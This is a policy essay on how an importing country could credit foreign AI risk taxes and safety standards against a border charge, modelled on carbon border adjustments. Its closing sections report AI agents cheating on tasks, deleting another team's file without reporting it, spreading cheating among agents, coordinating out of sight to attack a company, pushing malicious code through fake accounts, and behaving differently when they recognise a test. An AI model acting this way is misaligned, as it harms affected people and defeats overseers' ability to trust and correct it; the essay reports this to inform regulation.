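Subtracting every subsidy would be excessive. Most governments, probably including the importing country's, support their technology industries in some way, and a subsidy for a data center may have nothing to do with the risk tax. American law denies a credit for a foreign income tax if the foreign government uses the tax to subsidize the taxpayer and sets the subsidy by reference to the tax or its base. An importing country could apply a similar test and subtract computing support that goes only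 to developers that pay the risk tax, or that grows with their tax bills.

A government could get around this test by giving every developer a flat grant in the year the tax begins. The importing country might then presume that the grant is linked to the tax and let the developer rebut this. The importing country would be under strong pressure to subtract too much, because World Trade Organization rules let countries put extra duties on subsidized goods but provide no equivalent for services.

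Treating tax relief for safety research like any other rebate is simpler than making an exception for it, and avoids rewarding the same work twice. The relief reduces what the developer pays, and if the research works, the developer already benefits from a lower estimate of harm. An exception would be easier to justify here than for other rebates, though, because the importing country wants the research.

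### Which taxes are taxes on risk?

The most useful test of a foreign tax is whether it falls when the developer makes its model safer. A tax on AI revenue fails this test. At 7%, the tax on our developer's $500 million of sales would be $35 million, more than the entire $32.5 million border charge, so if the importing country credited it, the developer would owe nothing at the border. A safeguard that halved the expected harm would then save the developer no tax in either country, whereas without the credit it would save $16.25 million.

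The treatment of the main candidates below is an inference from this test and from the EU's refusal to count ordinary fuel taxes.

| Payment abroad | What determines the bill | Suggested credit |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on expected harm | Assessed risk | Full, up to the border charge |
| Compute tax | Computing power used | None, unless the rate varies with risk |
| Tax on tokens or AI revenue | Sales | None |
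| Digital services tax | Revenue from users in the taxing country | None |
| One-time levy payable in shares | Usually the company's size or value | None |
| Fine for breaking a safety rule | The offense | None |

Compute taxes are the hardest case to decide. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage, so a government might reasonably tax compute as a rough proxy for risk. A compute tax also raises costs abroad, which reduces what developers gain by moving there. But a careful developer pays the same tax as a reckless one that uses the same amount of compute. Compute is linked to risk much more loosely than diesel is to carbon dioxide, and the EU doesn't give credit even for diesel taxes.

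A partial credit makes sense if the tax rate depends on safety. Suppose the home jurisdiction charges $20 million on the compute behind these sales, but only $12 million if the model passes a demanding independent test. A developer that fails the test pays an extra $8 million because of its model's risk, and the importing country could credit that $8 million. A developer that passes gets no credit for its $12 million, but should already face a lower border charge because its model is safer.

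Another problem with digital services taxes is that there is normally no foreign payment on the sales that the border charge covers. A French digital services tax, for example, doesn't fall on sales to customers in Japan.

Levies payable in shares, such as the one Senator Sanders proposes, mainly transfer part of a company's ownership to the public. The amount owed doesn't depend on how dangerous the company's models are. But a government could base a levy on expected harm and accept shares as payment. Under that levy, the company should receive a credit for the shares' market value on the day of transfer, minus anything it later gets back, for instance by repurchasing them at a discount.

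### What income tax law adds

Governments were deciding which foreign taxes to credit long before CBAM existed. The United States has credited foreign income taxes since 1918, and its rules already address several problems that an AI border charge would face.

Under American law, whether a foreign tax can be credited depends on how it works rather than what the government calls it. In *PPL Corp. v. Commissioner* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a credit for a British tax on privatized utilities. As written, the tax fell on the difference between two valuations of each company, but the Court held that it was in substance a tax on excess profits. By the same reasoning, an "AI safety levy" calculated on revenue would earn no credit, while a license fee that rises with a model's assessed danger might qualify.

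The payment must also be compulsory. An American company gets no credit for paying more than foreign law requires, and it must use realistic opportunities to reduce its foreign bill. A full credit makes a company indifferent to what it pays abroad, so if the importing country credited voluntary payments, our developer could give the $19.5 million it owes at the border to its home government instead, at no cost to itself. American law likewise refuses to credit soak-up taxes, which a foreign government charges only to the extent that another country will credit them.

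A payment doesn't count as a tax if the payer gets a specific economic benefit in return. An oil company's royalty for the right to drill is the usual example. For AI, this would exclude fees for using a government's data center or accessing its data.

The United States also caps the credit at the American tax on the company's foreign income and calculates the cap separately for different types of income. An importing country could set separate caps for different types of harm. Suppose its $32.5 million charge consists of $20 million for cyberattacks and $12.5 million for catastrophic accidents. The home jurisdiction taxes only the cyberattack risk, at $1.25 for every $1 the importing country charges, and collects $25 million. With a single overall cap, the developer would get credit for all $25 million and owe $7.5 million. With separate caps, the credit would stop at $20 million, and the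 developer would owe the full $12.5 million for the untaxed accident risk. Separate caps are better for safety if officials can estimate the two harms separately.

### Taxes levied by states and provinces

The home tax may come from a state or province instead of a national government. This could happen in the United States, where states often regulate before Congress does. Resources for the Future examines the issue for carbon in California, where an allowance cost about $28 in late 2025.

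Averaging a regional carbon price across a whole country can bring it close to zero. Resources for the Future cites an estimate of about $25 a tonne for the parts of the United States that have a carbon price, but only about $3 across all American emissions. For the industrial goods that CBAM covers, the national average would be even closer to zero. If the deduction were based on that average, California's exporters would get almost no credit for the carbon price they pay.

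Even a California average would be well below $28, because the state gives industry many free allowances. Its benchmark for these is generally 90% of an industry's average emissions per unit of output, while the EU uses the stricter average of the cleanest tenth of plants. A Californian plant that does no better than its state's benchmark can receive most or all of its allowances free and so have little to deduct.

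Suppose California taxes the expected harm from AI at 40 cents per $1, Texas doesn't tax it, and each state accounts for half of the national total of expected harm. The national average tax is then 20 cents. Two developers, one in each state, each face a $32.5 million border charge before credit. With a credit for the national average, each gets $6.5 million off and pays $26 million at the border. The Californian has also paid $13 million at home, so it pays $39 million in total, while the Texan pays only the $26 million. The credit would reward moving to Texas and give California a reason to repeal its tax. Crediting actual payments would make each developer's total $32.5 million.

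Crediting actual payments also means the importing country doesn't have to study every state's tax system. But it encourages what trade economists call reshuffling. A steel company might export from its plants in California and supply American customers from plants elsewhere, without cutting emissions. An AI developer could do this more easily if California taxed only services that run on Californian servers. The developer could send foreign customers' requests to servers in California and everyone else's to servers in Texas, using the same model for both. The importing country could prevent this by crediting a state tax only if it applies to all of the developer's services, wherever the servers are.

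Some foreign governments may still resent an importing country for treating their regions differently. Resources for the Future notes that they could see this as interference in domestic politics. It recommends making the rules as automatic as possible and using bilateral agreements to settle how they apply. A credit for documented payments fits that advice fairly well, because officials would assess a developer's receipts and would not need to rank California against Texas.

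## How can a safety standard be compared with a tax?

A developer under a safety standard has spent money on precautions and made its model less dangerous, but it has no tax payment to deduct from the border charge. The importing country has to decide how much of the charge, if any, to waive because of the standard.

### What a regulated developer doesn't pay

*Border Carbon Adjustments*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Keen, Parry and Roaf (2021), splits the cost of a carbon price into two parts. A company pays to cut some of its emissions, for instance by buying cleaner equipment, and it pays the government for the emissions that remain. A company under a regulation that achieves the same cut bears only the first cost. Unless the cuts are deep, that is the smaller of the two, so the regulated company has a clear cost advantage even though both companies pollute equally.

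The AI developer's model in the earlier example causes $8 of expected harm per $100 of sales without special precautions. Suppose that cutting this harm by *a* dollars costs (2/15)*a*² dollars. The formula is invented, but it reflects how companies can usually start with cheap safeguards before they have to turn to expensive ones. Once the developer has cut *a* dollars of harm, avoiding one more dollar costs (4/15)*a* dollars.

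A domestic developer that pays $1 of tax per $1 of expected harm will add safeguards until avoiding another dollar of harm would cost $1. At that point, it has cut expected harm by $3.75, leaving $4.25. It spends $1.88 on safeguards and pays $4.25 in tax, for a total of about $6.13.

The foreign developer's home jurisdiction requires it to cut harm by $3, from $8 to $5. The safeguards cost the developer $1.20, and it pays no tax. Avoiding the last dollar of harm costs 80 cents, so a tax of 80 cents per $1 of harm would have led to the same precautions. This rate is the standard's price equivalent, which economists usually call a shadow price. But under such a tax, the developer would also have paid $4 on the remaining $5 of harm. The dispute over crediting standards is largely about whether to treat the developer as if it had paid that $4.

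Keen and colleagues conclude that a regulated foreign company's cost advantage is a reason not to exempt it from a border charge. They add that the environmental case for charging it is weaker, because production that moves abroad stays about as clean as it was at home. In the AI example, expected harm rises from $4.25 to $5 per $100 when a customer switches from the domestic developer to the regulated foreign one. It would rise to $8 if there were no foreign standard.

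### Four options for crediting

Dominioni and Esty (2023), in *Designing Effective Border Carbon Adjustment Mechanisms*, sort the possible carbon border charges by which foreign policies they credit:

- none;
- explicit carbon prices, meaning carbon taxes and emissions trading, as in the EU;
- effective carbon prices, which also include policies that make emitting more expensive indirectly, such as fuel taxes;
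- all climate policies, including ordinary regulation, which they call the "wide-open" approach.

Counting energy taxes as part of a carbon price can reverse the ranking of two countries. By OECD estimates, the explicit carbon price outside road transport was about €4 a tonne in the Netherlands and €6 in South Korea. Adding energy taxes raised the Dutch figure to €54 and the Korean one to €10.

Dominioni and Esty oppose denying all credit because it would provoke trading partners. When the EU extended its carbon market to international flights in 2012, China, India and the United States passed laws that forbade their airlines to comply, and China blocked a $4 billion order for Airbus planes. The EU then suspended the rule for flights beyond Europe.

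Dominioni and Esty also reject the wide-open approach, which Janet Yellen supported as US Treasury Secretary. It would require officials to estimate what the last tonne of avoided emissions costs under every kind of policy in every trading partner. Nobody can observe these costs, and they differ between companies and industries. The resulting charges would rest on hidden assumptions that exporters could dispute. They therefore prefer to credit effective prices.

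An AI safety standard would earn an explicit credit only under the wide-open approach, except perhaps one that lets developers who exceed it sell credits to those who fall short. Dominioni and Esty count such tradable standards among effective prices, and trading would give officials a market price to use.

### Turning a standard into a price

*Border Carbon Adjustments without Full (or Any) Carbon Pricing* (Pizer and Campbell, 2021) explains how officials could convert a regulation into an equivalent tax. It describes a regulation by the amount of emissions it exempts and a price on emissions above that amount. The price should be the cost of avoiding the last ton, which is usually higher than the average cost. The foreign AI standard exempts $5 of harm per $100 of sales and has a price of 80 cents per $1 of harm above that. The average cost of the avoided harm is 40 cents per $1, so an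 official who used the average would get half the right figure.

Pizer and Campbell designed their method mainly for the United States, which might want a border charge without having a national carbon price. Suppose the importing country has no AI risk tax and instead requires its developers to cut expected harm to $4.25 per $100 of sales. They spend $1.88 per $100 on safeguards and owe nothing more. Charging the foreign developer for its full $5 of remaining harm would be excessive. The method would exempt the first $4.25 and charge for the other 75 cents at a rate of $1 per dollar of harm, which is what it cost the importing country's developers to avoid their last dollar of harm. The foreign developer would pay $3.75 million on its $500 million of sales. Including safeguards, its costs would be $1.95 per $100, close to the $1.88 that domestic developers spend.

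An importing country with a risk tax has no exempt amount, because its own developers pay for every dollar of remaining harm. Pizer and Campbell would then base the border charge on the difference between what the two countries charge, which they describe in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, as how much companies pay their governments on net. The importing country charges $5 on the foreign developer's remaining harm and the home jurisdiction charges nothing, so by this logic the border charge is the full $5, or $25 million. The 80 cents isn't counted, because it is a price on harm above the exempt amount and the developer causes no harm above that amount.

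Pizer and Campbell admit that estimating a price nobody observes would be hard in practice. Resources for the Future's *Border Carbon Adjustments 101*, which they co-wrote, also warns that administrators would struggle to set up and defend such an accounting system.

### Letting the measurement do the work

Boute argues in *Accounting for carbon pricing in third countries* that the EU doesn't need to convert standards into prices, because the CBAM charge depends on the emissions from making each product. If a regulation forces a steel plant to become more efficient, or bans its dirtiest process, the plant emits less and the importer surrenders fewer certificates. The charge therefore reflects regulation, which critics accuse CBAM of ignoring. Boute quotes the economists Stern and Lankes, who also argue that a measurement of carbon content already includes the effect of past policies.

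With this approach, officials don't have to decide which laws count as climate policy, which is difficult because a rule against local air pollution may also reduce carbon emissions. They don't have to estimate how much each law achieved or guess what the plant would have emitted without it. They also don't need figures on compliance costs, which regulators have often predicted badly.

In a dispute over American restrictions on shrimp imports, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled that a country may require foreign programs to be comparable in effectiveness to its own, but not essentially the same. Critics say the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) requires essentially the same program because it credits only carbon prices. Boute replies that exporters from a country that prefers regulation still face a lower charge. He adds that the EU can't fairly be blamed for refusing to convert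 regulations into prices when no established method exists. The ruling concerned trade in goods, so it is uncertain how far its reasoning would apply to AI services.

This works for AI as it did in the earlier example, where a rule cut expected harm to $24 million. The standard here lowers the border charge from $40 million to $25 million. The importing country doesn't need to know whether the safeguards came from a law, an insurer or the developer's own caution.

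### When officials use default values

The argument fails if the charge isn't based on the model's own risk. Under the CBAM rules as Boute described them in 2024, a product would get a default value if it had neither adequate emissions data from the plant nor reliable data for its country. The default would equal the average of the worst-performing tenth of EU plants. An importer would then pay the same whether or not the plant followed a strict foreign standard. Electricity imports get default values unless they meet special conditions, so a rule that made foreign power stations cleaner might not lower the charge.

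For AI, the default might be the $8 figure for a model without special precautions. The regulated developer would then owe $40 million, and its total cost would be $9.20 per $100 of sales, 50% more than its domestic rival's $6.13.

A lower default creates a different problem, because it can leave a foreign developer with no reason to become safer. Keen and colleagues suggest that a carbon border charge could at first use the average emissions of domestic producers as the default and let foreign companies prove that they do better. This is partly to ease the change for countries with dirtier industries. In the AI example, this default would be $4.25 per $100. A foreign developer with no safeguards would pay that at the border and nothing else, although its model causes $8 of harm. It would have a cost advantage of $1.88 over the domestic developer.

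A separate default for each well-enforced standard would be better. If models that comply with the foreign standard typically cause $5 of harm, but officials aren't sure about a particular model, they could assume $5.50. The charge would be $27.5 million, and the developer could lower it by documenting the model's own risk. This credits the standard for its results without requiring anyone to estimate a price.

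### Should compliance costs count?

Boute concedes that measuring emissions doesn't compensate a company for what it spent on compliance, which can exceed the carbon price. Jarsulic (2021), in *What the European Union's Proposed Trade Tax on Carbon Means*, a report for the think tank Center for American Progress, considers this a form of double taxation. He wants border charges to credit the cost of regulation and says there are well-established ways to measure that cost.

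It may well be possible to estimate what an industry spends on pollution control, but converting that into a carbon price for one product is harder. Boute points out that the main efforts to measure countries' total carbon prices, by the OECD and in a study for the World Bank, include fuel taxes but leave out regulation.

Even with good cost data, the deduction would be unfair to domestic developers, who cannot deduct the cost of their own safeguards. Subtracting the foreign developer's $1.20 of safeguards from the $5 charge on its remaining harm would leave it paying $3.80 at the border and $5 in total. A deduction would also reward waste, since a developer that met the standard in an unnecessarily expensive way would owe less. The deduction makes more sense where officials use the $8 default, because it lowers the total from $9.20 to $8, but that is still far above what the domestic developer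 pays.

### Five charges on the same model

The table compares the possible treatments of the regulated developer. The total cost includes $1.20 for safeguards.

| Treatment at the border | Border charge on $500 million of sales | Developer's total cost per $100 of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Default value, no credit | $40 million | $9.20 |
| Default value minus compliance cost | $34 million | $8.00 |
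| Measured remaining harm | $25 million | $6.20 |
| Measured remaining harm, with the price equivalent deducted from the rate | $5 million | $2.20 |
| Exemption | None | $1.20 |

A domestic developer's total is about $6.13, so a charge on measured remaining harm comes closest to equal treatment. Keen and colleagues give a formula for the charge that would make costs exactly equal. It multiplies the difference between the two countries' rates by the remaining foreign harm, which gives $5 here. It then subtracts 7.5 cents, because the domestic developer spends 67.5 cents more on safeguards than the foreign one but saves 75 cents in tax. The result is $4.925 per $100 of sales, or about $24.6 million in all.

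The developer could remove the small difference by adding safeguards that avoid another 75 cents of harm. These would cost 67.5 cents and reduce its border charge by 75 cents, so its costs would match the domestic developer's exactly. This works only if it can add the safeguards for customers in the importing country alone. Adding them for all $5 billion of its worldwide sales would cost about $34 million and save less than $4 million at the border.

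Deducting the price equivalent as well would count the standard twice. The safeguards already reduce the measured harm from $8 to $5, which saves the developer $15 million. If the importing country also cut its rate from $1 to 20 cents because of the same safeguards, the developer would save another $20 million. The developer would then get $35 million of relief for precautions that cost $6 million.

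An actual tax of 80 cents in the home jurisdiction would lead to the same precautions and the same $5 million border charge. But the developer would also pay $20 million to its home government, bringing its total cost to $6.20 per $100 of sales. Under the standard, no government collects that $20 million. The credit would also remove most of the incentive to take further precautions, because a developer charged 20 cents per $1 of harm has no reason to add a safeguard that costs 80 cents per $1 of harm avoided.

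Compliance costs matter more when a standard is very strict. If the home jurisdiction required a $7 cut in harm, the safeguards alone would cost $6.53, more than the domestic developer's whole bill. The border charge on the remaining $1 of harm would bring the total to $7.53. An importing country that cared only about equal costs should exempt this developer. However, a domestic developer with the same safeguards would also pay $1 in tax, and the charge is modest at $5 million.

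### An efficiency argument for the larger credit

*Principles for Pareto Efficient Border Carbon Adjustment* (Keen and Kotsogiannis, 2024) presents the most serious challenge to this conclusion. It takes foreign climate policy as fixed and looks for the border charge that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other charge could make one country better off without harming the other. It finds that this charge should treat price equivalents exactly like carbon taxes, and therefore calls the EU's approach misconceived.

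In the simplest case, both countries use the same technology, emissions per unit are fixed and demand doesn't react to prices. The charge is then the difference between the domestic emissions price and the foreign one, whether explicit or equivalent, multiplied by the foreign emissions per unit. With the AI figures, the charge is 20 cents times $5, or $1 per $100 of sales, which is the $5 million option in the table.

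Michael Keen co-wrote both this paper and the IMF paper that favors charging regulated companies on competitiveness grounds. The two papers have different aims. The later one notes that its results do not depend on the goal of a level playing field, and it assumes perfect competition and identical companies within each country. The AI industry is very different, with a few big developers that choose where to locate.

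The result also depends on how the foreign rule works. Keen and Kotsogiannis assume that regulated companies produce as much as they would if they paid the price equivalent and got the money back as a lump sum. That assumption fits a limit on total harm. Suppose the home jurisdiction caps the developer's total expected harm at $250 million a year, and the developer has reached the cap with $5 billion of sales. To sell another $100 of services that cause $5 of harm, it must avoid $5 of harm elsewhere, which costs about 80 cents per $1 of harm, or $4 in total. The developer therefore takes into account all but $1 of the new harm when it decides whether to expand, and a border charge of $1 would cover the rest.

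Under a standard for each model or service, by contrast, the developer can double its sales, and with them its total harm, as long as every service meets the standard. Another $100 of sales costs it $1.20 in safeguards, but it doesn't account for any of the $5 of remaining harm. The efficient charge is then close to $5 per $100 of sales, or $25 million. Extending this reasoning to AI is an inference, but it means that efficiency and equal treatment lead to similar conclusions for rules on how developers must test or guard a model that don't limit how many people may use it.

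A cap on total harm would deserve more credit. Even so, the developer would pay only $1.20 per $100 on average and keep much of its incentive to move to the home jurisdiction. The importing country would have to choose between pricing an additional sale correctly and discouraging relocation.

Keen and Kotsogiannis also consider an importing country that cares only about itself. Such a country would give no credit for the cost of foreign precautions. It would charge for the harm it suffers from foreign production, adjust that charge if it undertaxes its own producers, and add a tariff to improve its terms of trade.

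### If nobody knows what the safeguards cost

The price equivalent of 80 cents assumes that officials know what the safeguards required by the foreign standard cost. Much of that information would come from the developer, which wants a larger credit. The table shows the effect of safeguards costing 50% less or 50% more than assumed.

| Cost of safeguards per $100 of sales | Price equivalent per $1 | Charge with price equivalent deducted | Charge on measured remaining harm |
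|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | $0.40 | $15 million | $25 million |
| $1.20 | $0.80 | $5 million | $25 million |
| $1.80 | $1.20 | None | $25 million |

A developer that persuaded officials its safeguards cost $1.80 instead of $1.20 would pay no charge. Costs also differ between companies, so one national price equivalent would give some developers too much credit and others too little. The charge on remaining harm requires a good estimate of that harm but no estimate of costs. The harm may be harder to estimate for AI than for carbon, but a credit for the price equivalent requires the same estimate.

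Cost uncertainty also affects whether the home jurisdiction was right to choose a standard. The economist Martin Weitzman examined this choice in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A tax fixes the price of harm and lets the amount of harm vary with the cost of precautions, while a standard fixes the amount and lets the cost vary. Suppose a government does not yet know whether safeguards are cheap or expensive, and the costs in the top and bottom rows of the table are equally likely. It must choose between a $1 tax and a standard that cuts harm by $3.75. The tax leads to a cut of $7.50 if safeguards are cheap and $2.50 if they are expensive. The cost of safeguards plus the remaining harm averages $5.50 per $100 of sales under the tax and $6.13 under the standard.

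The tax performs better because it leads developers to add more safeguards when they are cheap and fewer when they are expensive. But the calculation treats every dollar of harm as equally bad. Weitzman showed that a standard is better when damage rises steeply enough with each additional unit. If safeguards are expensive, remaining harm reaches $5.50 under the tax but stays at $4.25 under the standard. If anything above $5 would overwhelm hospitals or banks, the standard could easily be the better choice.

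### Rare catastrophes

A safety standard may achieve the most by making catastrophes less likely, but this benefit may barely show in an average of expected harm. Suppose a model sold in the importing country causes $20 million of fraud a year and also has a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $5 million to the expected yearly harm. A foreign standard that made it ten times less likely would lower this to $500,000, so the border charge should fall by $4.5 million. That is a small reward for a large gain in safety, and officials probably could not measure such a change.

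If officials leave catastrophes out of their assessments because they have no record of any, the charge will be $20 million with or without the standard. The developer still shouldn't receive a credit. Domestic developers pay nothing for catastrophic risk either, and a credit would waive part of the charge for fraud in return for precautions against catastrophes. The importing country would do better to set its own binding limit on catastrophic risk for every model sold there. A developer could use compliance with an equally strict foreign standard as evidence that it meets the limit.

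Alternatively, officials might add the same $5 million to every powerful model's assessment because they can't tell which models are safer. This is the default-value problem again. In this case the foreign standard deserves credit, and officials could add a smaller amount, perhaps $2 million, for models that are shown to comply with it.

Boute observes that regulation also reduces emissions more predictably than a carbon tax, because companies can keep running dirty plants as long as they pay the tax. A rich AI developer could likewise pay $5 million a year and leave the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Most people would probably pay more than the expected loss to avoid an irreversible disaster. For such risks, paying the border charge should not excuse a developer from meeting the safety limit.

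### Outright bans

A ban has no observable price because the banned activity disappears. Its cost is the profit the banned product would have earned, which officials could only guess. But they don't need that figure if they measure the remaining harm. Suppose a foreign government bans a feature that automates cyberattacks, and the feature accounted for $3 of the model's $8 of harm per $100 of sales. Once the developer removes it, measured harm falls to $5 per $100 of sales and the charge falls to $25 million.

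A credit based on the ban's price equivalent could be far too large. If giving up the feature cost the developer $9 in lost profit per $100 of sales, the ban would appear to have a price of at least $3 per $1 of avoided harm, well above the domestic rate. Deducting that price would remove the entire border charge, including the part for fraud and other harm that the ban doesn't affect. As with foreign taxes, a separate cap for each type of harm would prevent this.

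Measuring the service as sold also means that a ban applying only at home earns no credit. A government might forbid the feature for its own residents but let developers offer it abroad. The model sold in the importing country would still cause $8 of harm, and its developer would owe the full $40 million.

If a ban stops developers from building a dangerous model, there is no service to import and nothing to charge. The home jurisdiction might ask for lower charges on its developers' other models in return. But the ban does not make those models safer, and a discount on them would give the developers a cost advantage over rivals in the importing country. The importing country could instead apply the same ban to every model sold there. Keen and colleagues mention this alternative for carbon, where holding imports to domestic emissions rules would amount to banning the dirtiest ones, and warn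 that it raises its own legal and trade problems.

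## Can the risk of AI models be measured well enough to set a credit?

AI risk has no common unit like the tonne used for carbon emissions. The earlier examples put a foreign model's expected harm at $8 per $100 of sales, or $6.50 with added safeguards, but current methods can't support figures that exact. They can probably sort models into a few broad levels of risk, which is enough for a rough border charge but leaves large errors in what individual developers pay.

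### Compute and capability

The easiest measure to check is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Lawmakers already use it to decide which models need closer oversight. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

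A credit based on compute would ignore a developer's safeguards, as a compute tax would. Compute also understates the ability of a small model trained on a larger model's outputs.

A capability threshold tracks danger more closely. Evaluators test whether a model can, for example, carry out a cyberattack without help, and stricter rules apply above a certain score. But NIST, the American standards agency, warns that evaluators increasingly have to watch for loopholes in their own tasks, because a model can get a high score without solving the problem. A threshold also sorts models into only two groups, so a model just below it is treated the same as a harmless one.

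Capability is also a poor guide to how a model behaves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in 2026 that every model in one set of cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not cheat more or less than others. AISI thinks the differences in cheating come largely from how each developer trains its models, so two equally capable models could deserve quite different charges.

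### A risk model, step by step

Setting a tax requires a dollar figure, which quantitative risk models are meant to produce. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a technical report from the research group SaferAI, presents nine such models for cyberattacks. Its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains the method. The steps below use invented figures to apply the method to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

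1. Analysts break the attack into the stages that criminals must complete, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hacking methods.
2. They estimate the harm that criminals would do with little or no AI. If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, this baseline is $20 million a year.
3. They choose indicators of how much an AI model might help, such as its scores on certain benchmarks.
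4. Experts estimate how a model with those scores would change each number. Suppose they expect 120 groups, 25 attempts each, an 8% success rate and $250,000 of damage per success. The harm is then $60 million, so the model has added $40 million.
5. A computer repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing values from the range of the experts' estimates. This technique, Monte Carlo simulation, gives a range of results instead of a single figure.

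The $40 million happens to match the border charge in the earlier example. If each of the four estimates in step 4 could be up to 25% too high or too low, the added harm would fall between about $15 million and $73 million in nine out of ten simulations. If all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, it could range from zero to about $126 million. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the experts have to judge how a benchmark score will change criminals' behavior.

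The SaferAI report finds that AI makes attacks faster and more effective, and lets them reach more targets. It proposes using risk models to help security teams set priorities and policymakers set risk thresholds. A wide range of estimates is less of a problem for those uses than for setting a tax bill.

The method also does not determine which developer should pay. If criminals could easily switch to a rival's model, withdrawing any one model would prevent very little harm, and every developer could argue that its contribution was close to zero. A tax authority would probably have to estimate the combined harm from all similar models and divide it among their developers in proportion to how much people use each model.

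Insurance premiums are also in dollars, and an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. But a policy covers only losses for which the developer is legally liable, and only up to a limit. A policy that pays at most $1 billion would cover $10,000 of the $5 million in expected harm from the earlier one-in-100,000 catastrophe. A rich developer may also buy no insurance. Premiums could be useful for frequent, moderate harm, such as lost data, where insurers have past claims to use in estimating the risk.

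### Gray Swan's cheating test

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the best public comparison so far of how models behave. It has 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models. Gray Swan writes the test questions itself and keeps them private so that they stay out of training data.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means getting a good score on a task by cheating. It tests 20 models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

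| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI (US) | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google (US) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic (US) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google (US) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | US and Chinese companies | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI (US) | 50.9% |
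| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google (US) | 62.8% |

The open-weight models include some from Nvidia in the United States and from Z.ai and Moonshot in China, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

These results are a serious problem for credits based on nationality. The best and worst models are both American, and their cheating rates differ almost eightyfold. OpenAI and Google are both based in California, so the same state law covers them. If the importing country exempted all American models, it would exempt the two that cheated most while charging Chinese models that cheated less. A credit for each developer would also be too broad, because Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon. The credit should apply to a specific model version and end when a new version replaces it.

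National rules may still matter, because they could rule out the worst practices in ways that a cheating test doesn't detect, and no current law sets a limit on reward hacking that the test could check. But officials can infer very little about how often a given model cheats from its home jurisdiction.

### What the cheating rate leaves out

A cheating rate counts incidents without weighing the damage. Deleting another team's file and breaking into another company's servers each count as one. The rate also depends on how the tester defines cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that he was testing its "ability" at chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games without disclosing it. When he defined the model's "own ability" as its own reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, but the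 clearer instruction apparently made a large difference.

Models also rank differently on different dangers. Another Gray Swan benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5%, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). Attacks succeeded 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. To combine such results into one tax rate, officials would have to decide how many dollars of harm each percentage point represents, which the tests don't measure.

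The success rate for a single attempt can exaggerate the difference in risk between two models when an attacker can try many times. The chance that one attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, more than twice as high. But someone who made 50 attempts, each with the same independent chance, would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once with the first model and a 96% chance with the second.

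Testing agents one at a time also misses how they behave in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

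Chance also makes the measured cheating rate uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If a border charge rose in proportion to the cheating rate and came to $20 million at 4.1%, the correct charge could be anywhere from about $6 million to $38 million.

### Models that recognize a test

An AI model, unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, may behave differently when an inspector is present. Some of the best evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. The model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations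 in nine of 43 runs.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports AISI's tests of eight models in 100 similar scenarios, this time fully simulated. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.3% for Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, and 0% for Claude Opus 5.5.

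The measured improvement is very large. If a border charge were proportional to the attack rate, a model with Mythos 5's rate might be charged $40 million and one with Mythos 5.1's rate $200,000. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended and respect their limits. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from safer models and how much from models recognizing the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

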